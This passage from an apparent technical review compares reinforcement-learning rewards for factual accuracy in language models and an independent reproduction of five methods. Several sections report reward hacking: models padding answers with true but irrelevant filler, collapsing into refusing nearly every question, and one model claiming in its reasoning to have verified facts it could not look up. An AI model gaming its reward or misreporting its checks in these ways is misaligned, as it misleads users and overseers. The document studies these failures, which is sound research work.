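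The table also compares offline and online training. DPO, the offline method, reached almost the same precision as the main GRPO model but had a far lower win rate, 37.8% against 54.4%. Xilun Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to both online training and the fuller reward. But their DPO pairs reflected only precision and length, so the fair comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. This comparison suggests that online training accounts for about 6 points of the gap and the relevance term for about 11.

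GPT-4o's preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. The reasoning model QwQ-32B won 68% of its comparisons with Qwen 2.5 32B, although its precision was 13 points lower. So a win rate above 50% is some evidence that the answers stayed relevant and readable, but not that they were accurate. The evidence for accuracy comes from VeriScore, which also supplied the training reward, though it used different language models for training and evaluation. Xilun Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks and that no human checked the results.

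In one example, a question about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the starting model gave a founder, an exact founding date in 1738 and a list of notable people that included the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, whom it called a psychiatrist. The trained model gave 1736, named no founder and left out most such details. It also added filler, such as a remark that the hospital provides a range of services. In its reasoning, it claimed to have verified the hospital's address before, although it could not look anything up.

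### Binary RAR's single verdict

Binary RAR uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, to read the prompt, the whole answer and eight retrieved passages, and return 1 unless it finds a contradiction. The model is instructed to accept omissions and any statement that the passages do not address. VeriScore would reject such statements.

Among the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators judged, search results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. At those rates, if claims were independent, an answer with twenty claims would have a 57% chance of containing no contradicted claim and almost no chance of having every claim supported. Binary RAR is therefore much more lenient than a rule that every claim must be true, because an answer can pass with an invented detail if none of the passages mentions it.

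The passages come from web pages that Tong Chen and colleagues collected before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and searched the web using the text of a reference answer to each prompt. These searches favour evidence on the points the reference answer covers, so errors on other points are more likely to go unnoticed.

They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which already reason before answering, with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with other rewards, including the share of supported claims measured by VeriScore and a general quality rating from 0 to 10 by an LLM judge. They tested the models on biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's claims that were unsupported.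 AlpacaEval is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference, adjusted for length. The last column is the average score on ten tests of general ability.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
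| GRPO, LLM judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On the larger model, Binary RAR produced the fewest hallucinations and kept the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5 points. The two were close in accuracy, tying on WildHallucinations, with Binary RAR ahead on the biographies. On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR cut the average hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, against 46.9% for VeriScore, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points. Binary RAR's advantage was thus mainly in quality on the larger model and mainly in accuracy on the smaller one.

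Binary RAR's lead in accuracy is more convincing because the test counted a claim as hallucinated unless the evidence supported it, a rule closer to the VeriScore baseline's training reward than to Binary RAR's own.

The LLM judge's reward raised the hallucination rate, as one would expect from *FLAME* for a reward based on general quality. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

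Binary RAR's biographies became shorter but kept most of their correct claims, although the reward gives no credit for detail. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

Tong Chen and colleagues stopped training when a model's score on any general test fell by more than 10%. They therefore ended the VeriScore runs at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but the published Qwen3-8B model trained with that reward had still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

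### How Binary RAR failed in other settings

To find out which part of the design mattered, Tong Chen and colleagues trained with three variants. The first turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward by passing any answer that scored at least 0.5. The model could still raise its reward by changing its style, and the quality of its answers fell. The second kept the fractional score but counted every claim that the documents did not contradict, so claims without evidence were no longer penalized. The model then produced true but less relevant statements. The third kept the single reading of the whole answer but replaced the verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned the styles that the verifier happened to rate highly.

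They conclude that Binary RAR works because it both judges the answer as a whole and gives only two possible scores. But the 0.5 threshold is a weak test of pass-or-fail scoring because it passes an answer in which half the claims are unsupported. A stricter threshold would have been closer to Binary RAR's rule.

Binary RAR also failed when the KL penalty was too weak. With β = 0.001, the model learned to give answers so short and uninformative that they contained few errors, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 fixed the problem. Tong Chen and colleagues do not name the model in this experiment, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because they chose 0.003 for that model and used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B without reporting the same collapse. If so, β = 0.001 was safe for Qwen3-8B but too low for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

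### Short answers under the same reward

A model can earn full marks from Binary RAR by always abstaining, but this did not happen. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, Qwen3-8B abstained 55.2% of the time after training. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

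The prompts in the first test told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and that instruction may matter a great deal. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included such an instruction. When they removed it from every test prompt, the model failed on all the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes a user's messages.

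Wang and colleagues also show that a low reward for abstaining can still produce a cautious model. They gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.1. On SimpleQA, training lowered the share of correct answers from their version of Qwen3-4B from 2.7% to 1.8%. The trained model got 13.0% wrong and left about 85% of questions unanswered. On TriviaQA, an easier set, correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. The training data included TriviaQA questions, which may explain the rise in correct answers there.

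### Two explanations for the same failure

Both Chen teams found that training on precision alone yields accurate answers that a judge rates lower. Xilun Chen and colleagues argue that a good long answer must be precise, detailed and relevant, and that a reward omitting one of these qualities lets the model score well while neglecting it. Adding terms to the reward prevents this and lets the developer choose a balance. Xilun Chen's team considers both the model with no detail term and the one with λ = 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether users want answers that stay close to the question or fuller ones with some related information.

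Tong Chen and colleagues blame the fractional score for giving partial credit to misleading changes of style, and for the noise that comes from splitting an answer into claims. A pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer changes only when the verifier finds a contradiction or stops finding one. They note that pass-or-fail rewards have also worked well in mathematics and code. They add that one rule covers both short and long answers and avoids the work of designing a continuous score.

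Binary RAR still requires some tuning. It relies on the KL penalty and early stopping to preserve detail and relevance, and β needed a different value for each model. Developers using Binary RAR choose β and when to stop training, much as those using FactGRPO set λ and μ to decide how much detail to trade for accuracy, but they have less control over which quality suffers.

The head-to-head experiment leaves the dispute open, because its VeriScore baseline, which Tong Chen and colleagues describe as the percentage of correct claims, had no relevance term. The baseline corresponds to FactGRPO's run on precision alone, which Xilun Chen and colleagues had rejected because it lowered the win rate. The experiment is good evidence against using precision as the whole reward, but not against the reward that Xilun Chen and colleagues recommend. Their paper doesn't include a pass-or-fail run.

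### A pass-or-fail score with penalties

For long answers, Wang and colleagues combined a pass-or-fail score with graded deductions. The score is 1 if a language model finds support in a set of reference documents for every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. They then subtract up to 0.2 for faults such as garbled or repeated text, and up to another 0.2 if the answer gives little information. The pass-or-fail test is stricter than Binary RAR's because a claim fails if the documents don't cover it. Wang and colleagues also left out the KL penalty that Tong Chen and colleagues rely on.

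The size of the penalty for thin answers explains much of what followed. A fully supported thin answer scores 0.8, while a rich one scores 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any fails. The rich answer has the higher expected score only if its chance of passing is above 80%. If it has fifteen more claims than a thin answer that is certain to pass, each extra claim must be about 98.5% likely to pass.

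Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. The table gives results on 100 biographies from FActScore and 100 questions from LongFact. Another language model checked the answers using web search.

| Model | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: correct claims | LongFact: claims per answer | LongFact: correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 19.7 | 19.1% | 23.3 | 84.7% |
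| MiMo-7B, after | 11.3 | 27.2% | 15.9 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 22.6 | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 8.0 | 75.7% | 14.7 | 97.3% |

Multiplying the columns gives the number of correct claims in an average answer. On LongFact, it fell from about 20 to about 14 for both models, so answers lost more than a quarter of their correct claims while precision rose by about 7 points. On biographies, where Qwen3-4B had been wrong most of the time, its correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1, while MiMo's fell from 3.8 to 3.1. The tradeoff looks good when a model knows little about its subject, but poor when the model was already about 90% accurate.

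Wang and colleagues also report the share of answers with no errors, which rose from 5% to 44% for Qwen3-4B's biographies. That measure counts a refusal as correct. In their manual check, the model refused about 30% of these questions, so refusals probably account for most of the 44%.

They tried two other ways to keep answers detailed. One gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the starting model's, but it did not raise the number of claims. They suspect that the starting model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. The other rewarded the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the starting model's. It lengthened answers late in training but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests. That ratio counted every claim, true or false, whereas FactGRPO's log(1 + S) counts only supported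 ones, so the result may not be evidence against detail terms in general.

Wang and colleagues report the most direct test of the dispute in their appendix, where they replaced the pass-or-fail score with the fraction S/T and kept the rest of the reward the same. The fraction did marginally better on the share of correct claims, and its advantage was smaller on the share of fully correct answers. Wang and colleagues thought the difference too small to discuss at length. This result fits poorly with Tong Chen and colleagues' explanation, because the fraction should have done clearly worse if partial credit were the main cause of reward hacking. However, the comparison covers only accuracy, and Binary RAR's largest advantage was in the general quality of the answers.

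### Whether to score the reasoning

Wang and colleagues examined whether the reward for long answers should also cover the reasoning that precedes them. They compared a reward that checked every claim in the reasoning, one that ignored the reasoning, and one that checked a short summary the model wrote at the end of its reasoning.

Checking everything improved performance on questions with a supplied document but worsened it on LongFact. They suggest that the judge mistook tentative steps that the model later corrected for final claims. Penalising a model for a wrong date it goes on to correct gives it less reason to reconsider its dates. Full checking also took a lot of computing, and they chose to check only the summary in their main experiments.

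The main results give only weak support for scoring the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the version with a checked summary got 75.7% of its biography claims right, against 52.2% for the version that ignored the reasoning. For MiMo, the version with a checked summary did worse, at 27.2% against 32.7%. On the other two long-form tests, the versions were within 1.5 points of each other. A sensible default would be to leave the reasoning unscored unless scoring it helps on a developer's own test.

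### Both rewards in one rerun

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) is the first of these papers to compare a combined reward with Binary RAR by training the same models with each. Its combined reward has FactGRPO's precision, detail and relevance terms. The description of this reward includes the formula but not the weights. The table shows averages over five sets of long-form questions, with VeriScore using GPT-5. F1 in the table is F1@K, which combines precision with an estimate of recall.

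| Model | F1: untrained | F1: combined | F1: Binary RAR | Precision: untrained | Precision: combined | Precision: Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

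The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points on F1. The combined reward is ahead on two models and Binary RAR on three. Neither helped the two smaller Qwen models much, if at all. Both helped the Llama models by raising recall, not precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, recall rose from 67.7 to 80.6 with the combined reward and to 81.0 with Binary RAR. Binary RAR gives no credit for detail, so its incentives are unlikely to explain a gain that large. A more likely cause is something common to both runs, such as the prompts or how the Llama models first learned to reason.

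These results are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Tong Chen and colleagues reported that Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the rerun, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, even though the models and the source of the questions were the same and the starting points were similar.

The two sets of results for FactGRPO differ mostly in the starting point. On the same five question sets, Llama 3.1 8B averages 42.0% before training and 65.8% after it in Xilun Chen and colleagues' paper, but 62.9% and 63.0% in the rerun. GPT-5 may have accepted more claims than the original VeriScore models. The rerun also gave the Llama models a preliminary supervised stage to teach them to reason. If the "untrained" row describes the model after that stage, it already includes some of the improvement that Chen and colleagues attribute to training. In their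 paper, the supervised stage alone added 10.9 points.

The rerun also has weaknesses. Its prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, whereas both original teams built theirs around chat data. The paper also proposes a rival method, so its researchers had more reason to tune that method than the two baselines. The results support the claim that the two rewards perform alike under one set of conditions better than the claim that neither works.

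### Credit for single claims

Combined and pass-or-fail rewards both give each answer a single score, so GRPO can reinforce an invented date along with the true claims around it. FARCA, the method of Xie and colleagues, instead matches each checked fact to the tokens that state it. It uses what they call counterfactual evidence attribution to estimate how reliable each verdict is, then adjusts both the reward and the advantage accordingly.

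They report that the method improves factuality and keeps training stable. Finer credit would address the complaint that noise in claim-checking misleads the model, while still scoring claims. It would not stop padding on its own, because a true statement about immigration law would still earn credit in an answer about Leon Wildes.

*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea without a reward. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning and labels it "reliable" if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable steps. On 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The model in training learns to write the reasoning, labels and rewritten answer itself. The cutoff for a reliable step works like the threshold for answering a short question.

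On Qwen3-8B, this supervised training raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and F1 from 65.6 to 69.1, more than either reward achieved in the same tests. Switching "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. Training a model to refuse whole questions did much worse, with an F1 of 30.2, because a refusal discards the parts of an answer that the model does know.

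The gain in precision came with much shorter answers, about 63% fewer tokens for Qwen3-8B, while estimated recall fell only from 79.4 to 73.1. Recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, so an answer can lose supported claims without lowering recall as long as K remain. The models may therefore have dropped more true detail than the fall in recall shows.

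## Independent reproduction: do the published gains hold?

The researchers who reran FactGRPO's reward and Binary RAR were proposing a rival method. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and universities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, published what they call the first independent reproduction of five methods for factual accuracy: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They had no method of their own in the comparison.

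They first rebuilt each method as its paper describes it, using the original code, data and trained models where these existed, and compared their results with the published ones. They then trained all five methods on the same starting model and scored them on the same questions, because no starting model or test set appears in all five papers.

### FactAlign and FAITH

FactAlign, which Huang and Chen published in 2024, trains offline like FLAME but uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs of answers. An answer counts as good if its F1@100, measured with SAFE, is above the model's own average. FactAlign also labels individual sentences, so training can penalize a false sentence without penalizing the rest of the answer. Huang and Chen sampled new answers from the model between rounds of training, which keeps the labelled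 answers close to what the model currently writes.

FAITH, which Dong and colleagues published in 2026, samples several answers to each training question and measures how far they agree. From this it estimates whether the model knows the answer and whether its response reflects that knowledge, which gives four possible states. It writes the state into the prompt and, during PPO training, adds a reward of 2, 1, −1 or −2 depending on the state. Appropriate refusals earn credit. A final stage corrects the answers with retrieved documents.

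### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

The table sets some of the published results beside the new ones. Arrows run from before training to after it.

| Method | Quantity | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, retrained small model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
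| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy on answered questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision on questions it seems to know, no retrieval | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's gain in accuracy as reproduced because it beat standard training, a supervised stage followed by ordinary DPO. But most of the gap arose because ordinary DPO lowered the model's accuracy score on biographies from 53.9 to 51.6. FLAME scored 54.2, only 0.3 points above the model trained with the standard supervised stage alone. The original paper reported a gain of 3.2 points for the same comparison.

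The reproduction did not confirm FLAME's other claim, that improving accuracy did not reduce helpfulness. The judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the standard model in 37.7% of comparisons. The original team had not released its reward models, so the reproduction used a supervised model with 70 billion parameters to grade its own answers for helpfulness. OpenAI had also retired the original judge, so the reproduction used another. With one training run, there is no way to tell whether the substitutes or the method caused the shortfall.

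FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, Llama 3 8B Instruct. On 190 prompts, unsupported claims per answer fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2), and by 3.1 points when the evidence came from an older copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. This is the clearest positive result in the reproduction, and it does not depend on the reproduction team's skill at training, because Huang and Chen trained the released model.

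When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model, Gemma 2B, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen mix into training, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without it. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on mixing in this data. That is plausible, but they never trained a version with it, so their conclusion rests largely on Huang and Chen's own test.

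### KnowRL's refusals

KnowRL's main reported result reproduced better than any other. An early version of the paper by Ren and colleagues reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and measured a rise from 2.00% to 5.71%.

The published accuracy measure leaves out questions that a model refuses. The untrained model refused 10.2% of the 500 questions and answered nine of the other 449 correctly. The released model refused 93.0% and answered two of the other 35 correctly. Its measured accuracy was therefore more than double the untrained model's, even though it gave fewer correct answers. Because it answered so few questions, one more correct answer would have raised its accuracy by almost three points.

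The current version of the KnowRL paper lists wrong answers and refusals separately, which removes the ambiguity. Its trained model refused 41% of SimpleQA questions instead of 93%. Ren and colleagues also added a 14-billion-parameter model, whose wrong answers fell from 83.0% to 68.3% while refusals rose from 13.3% to 26.3%. The current paper therefore gives a fairer picture than the figure the team reproduced, but the released model still refuses much more often than the one in the paper.

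Amatya and colleagues also trained KnowRL themselves, and four of their five main runs ended with the model refusing almost every question. The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals in each fifth of training. The "cold start" is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning.

| Run | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, settings from the paper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
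| No cold start, settings from the paper | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| The same, with a fault in the fact-check repaired | 7.4 | 15.2 | 82.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| No cold start, settings from the released code | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cold start, settings from the released code | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The released code uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times higher than the paper's. Its adapter is smaller than the one in the paper's early version but the same size as in the later version. A missing marker at the start of the reasoning cut the number of facts the checker found per response from 11.8 to 5.3. Repairing this fault did not prevent the collapse.

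The collapse is expected, because refusing earns more reward on average unless an answer is about two thirds likely to be right. Ren and colleagues had dropped the questions that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered correctly on its first attempt, so a model of similar size is probably wrong about most of the rest and would earn the most reward by refusing nearly all of them.

The cold start and short training probably explain why one run did not collapse. The cold start uses about 1,800 long answers by DeepSeek-R1, all correct, so it contains no refusals to copy. A model that hardly ever refuses gives GRPO almost no refusals to reinforce, and 150 steps at the lower learning rate are probably too few for them to spread. If so, the point for refusing had very little effect in that run. Its average reward settled at −0.64, compared with about −0.1 in the original.

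The model's refusal rate thus depends heavily on the learning rate and the supervised stage, even with the same reward. None of the team's runs settled at a rate between 0.2% and 97%. Answer length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones either. Ren and colleagues present a sharp fall in length during training as a sign that the model is learning to refuse concisely instead of fabricating, but the average length also fell in the collapsing runs, from 344 to 89 tokens.

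### FactGRPO and FAITH in short runs

The team ran FactGRPO for 400 training steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and by 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. Xilun Chen and colleagues had reported that precision rose by about 20 points and that the number of supported claims also increased.

The reward barely changed, averaging 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718 over successive blocks of 80 steps. The run therefore cannot show what happens when a model maximises that reward. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the run only bounds what the method can achieve with a tenth of the training budget.

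The team had also left the relevance term out of its first FactGRPO run. It repeated the run with the full reward and found no measurable difference. A judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's about a third of the time, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

In the reproduction, FAITH without its retrieval stage gained 0.33 points on average across four sets of questions, with results ranging from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.4. The published gain without retrieval was also small, at 1.2 points. The full system's published gain was about ten points, so most of the improvement seems to come from retrieval. The reproduction team could not test that stage because its training data and configuration were not available in time.

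FAITH's estimate of the model's knowledge was informative. On every set, the model's accuracy on questions classed as known was more than twice its accuracy on those classed as unknown. But the model refused almost none of the questions, although the estimator classed between 17% and 56% of them as unknown.

The target answers in FAITH's supervised stage are short strings from quiz datasets. The model's biographies averaged 274 words before training, three words after the supervised stage, and still three after PPO. Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factual accuracy, so Amatya and colleagues consider biographies a fair test. Biographies are a fair test of that claim, but this test doesn't measure how FAITH performs on the short questions it was trained on.

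### One starting model and one set of tests

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues applied every method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each method. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca-Fact instructions. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore checked the long ones. All figures in the table are percentages except those for supported claims.

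| Method | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
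| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

The untrained model declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, so training could make it worse. FLAME and FactAlign made little difference. KnowRL produced slightly longer biographies, and their precision fell by seven points, a statistically significant drop.

FactGRPO got 18 more SimpleQA questions right than the untrained model and 380 more wrong. Amatya and colleagues tested accuracy for significance, and by that measure FactGRPO looks no worse than the others, but it is much worse if false statements matter. The extra wrong answers came from the supervised stage, not the reward. After that stage alone, the model already got 5.4% right and 53.0% wrong, perhaps because the stage trains it to reason and then answer at length.

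Two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, but only after a language model had filtered out irrelevant claims. FAITH's biographies had a precision of 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each, so Amatya and colleagues call the gain an artefact. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325. This is the gain that depended on the choice of K.

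The tests were sensitive enough to flag a change of 0.017 as significant, so they would have detected gains close to the 20 points reported in the FactGRPO paper. They are weaker evidence against small improvements, particularly because each method was trained only once and the variation between runs is unknown.

### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues call claims "filler" if they are true but do not address the prompt. Each method that produced long biographies included filler in 178 to 223 of 490, while FAITH included it in one. FactGRPO's reward gives credit for filler.

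This reward matters most when the model doesn't know the person. An answer that only admits ignorance scores 0, but the same admission followed by facts about something else can score almost as high as a good biography. When the team's FactGRPO model did not recognize a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname and scored 0.75. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

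These answers came from the run without the relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1, which could not have raised the reward for a plain "I don't know" above theirs. In the rerun with the full reward, biographies with more filler still earned higher rewards on average.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their evidence shows that the reward favors filler, but not that training produced more of it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the bottom of the range. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims per biography and 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.0 of 19.9 for the untrained model and 4.4 of 17.6 for FactGRPO. The reward hardly rose in 400 steps, so one wouldn't expect much change.

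The original FactGRPO experiments provide better evidence that training increases filler, because the win rate fell below 50% whenever the reward lacked the relevance term. It is still unclear whether a weight of 0.1 on that term is enough to prevent filler in answers about people who don't appear in the model's training data, where filler raises the reward most. An average over six sets of questions might not show a problem with those answers.

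### Every reward applied to every method

Amatya and colleagues also scored each trained model's answers with every method's reward. If training works, a model's answers should score higher than the untrained model's under the reward used to train it. They left out FAITH's answers because one-word replies make per-word scores meaningless.

| Reward | Answers with the highest score | Did the method's own answers beat the untrained model's? |
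|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Untrained model | No, significantly lower |
| FactAlign | FactAlign | Yes, slightly |
| KnowRL | FLAME | No significant difference |
| FactGRPO | FactGRPO | Yes, but only on format |
| FAITH | FLAME | Not measured |

FactGRPO's reward requires an answer format that no other model had learned, and this alone accounts for FactGRPO's lead. With ordinary prompts, the only informative part of KnowRL's reward was the verdict on the final answer. The model didn't write the tags that the format term looks for, and the fact-check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which a question doesn't have.

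Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of accuracy. The table supports the claim that the rewards rate different answers as good. But it also suggests that training failed to raise the reward for FLAME and KnowRL, so those rewards may be good but badly optimised. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, and the reproduction cannot show which is right.

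### Online and offline training

FLAME and FactAlign train offline, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH train online. Neither group did better than the untrained model. The large losses on TruthfulQA came from two online methods that had changed the format of the model's answers.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the team also scored four of the models after their supervised stage alone. FactAlign starts from an instruction-tuned model and has no separate supervised stage. Reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant. In FactGRPO, reinforcement learning corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers but made 42 correct ones wrong.

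Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage fixes the length and format of the answers, so later training can't change the scores much. This explanation fits FAITH's three-word biographies. It fits the TruthRL experiments less well, because online training with a three-valued reward cut wrong answers there by more than half, and Wei and colleagues also found a gap between online and offline training.

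A simpler explanation is that the later stage hardly changed these models, whether the training was online or offline, so the results looked alike. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about online and offline training in general. It does show that a paper should report the results of its supervised stage separately, because readers may otherwise credit the reward with changes made in that stage.

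### What the small runs can and cannot show

FactGRPO is the method most worth rerunning. The team's run covered about a tenth of the training prompts. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, but the team trained only an adapter and kept the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶. KnowRL, which also trains an adapter, uses a rate ten times higher. The team's FactGRPO model quite possibly learned very little after its supervised stage.

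The number of missing steps is also uncertain. Xilun Chen and colleagues describe one pass over about 4,000 prompts on 32 training GPUs, with a batch size of one, but don't give the number of steps. Amatya and colleagues' estimate of about 3,700 steps assumes one prompt per step. If each GPU handled its own prompt, the original run would have taken only about 125 steps, and each would have been much less noisy because it averaged over 32 prompts.

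But the small number of reinforcement learning steps cannot explain the whole gap, because the results already differed after the supervised stage. In the original paper, that stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. When Amatya and colleagues trained on the same 3,000 released examples, precision went from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact. The adapter might explain the difference, or it might come from how the two teams ran VeriScore, which gave the untrained model a biography score nine points higher in the reproduction.

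FLAME had a different kind of disadvantage in the common test. Its supervised stage is meant to use the model's own answers to factual prompts, but the team reused supervised data from its earlier rebuild, in which the answers came from Llama 2 70B and from people. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore imitating a much larger model from another family, which is close to what FLAME was designed to avoid. The result is weak evidence of how well FLAME works as designed.

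The same allowance for a small budget doesn't apply to KnowRL, because its original recipe also used an adapter and 150 steps. The criticism of its released model doesn't depend on any training by Amatya and colleagues either, because the two correct answers out of 500 came from weights that Ren and colleagues had published, tested under the original protocol. FactAlign's modest gain is equally secure for the same reason.

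Amatya and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all five papers about mismatches between the papers and the released material. Only FAITH's researchers had replied by the time of publication. They supplied the missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that its configuration for Llama 3 was lost. The other discrepancies, including KnowRL's learning rate, remain unexplained, except for one apparent mismatch in FactGRPO. Its released configuration gives detail zero weight, but so does the main model in the paper.

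*Only Say What You Know*, the other paper to rerun FactGRPO's reward, also found little change in precision. It used a different set-up from Amatya and colleagues, so its agreement with them adds some evidence. Neither rerun followed the original recipe closely enough to show that the 23-point average gain was wrong, but together they make it unlikely that applying FactGRPO's reward to a new model on a modest budget will produce a gain that large.

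The reproduction covers neither TruthRL nor Binary RAR, and all its common comparisons use one model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models make fewer errors to begin with and may abstain more sensibly, so the results could differ in either direction. Repeating the FactGRPO run in full, with all weights trained and two or three random seeds, would address most of the objections above.

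## Computing cost: what a training run uses

Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO on two or three GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in this kind of training, while the original run used 72 GPUs. Hardware limits which rewards a team can test and how often it can repeat a run. Factual rewards are especially resource-intensive because checking facts requires large models and web searches.

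### Four jobs in every step

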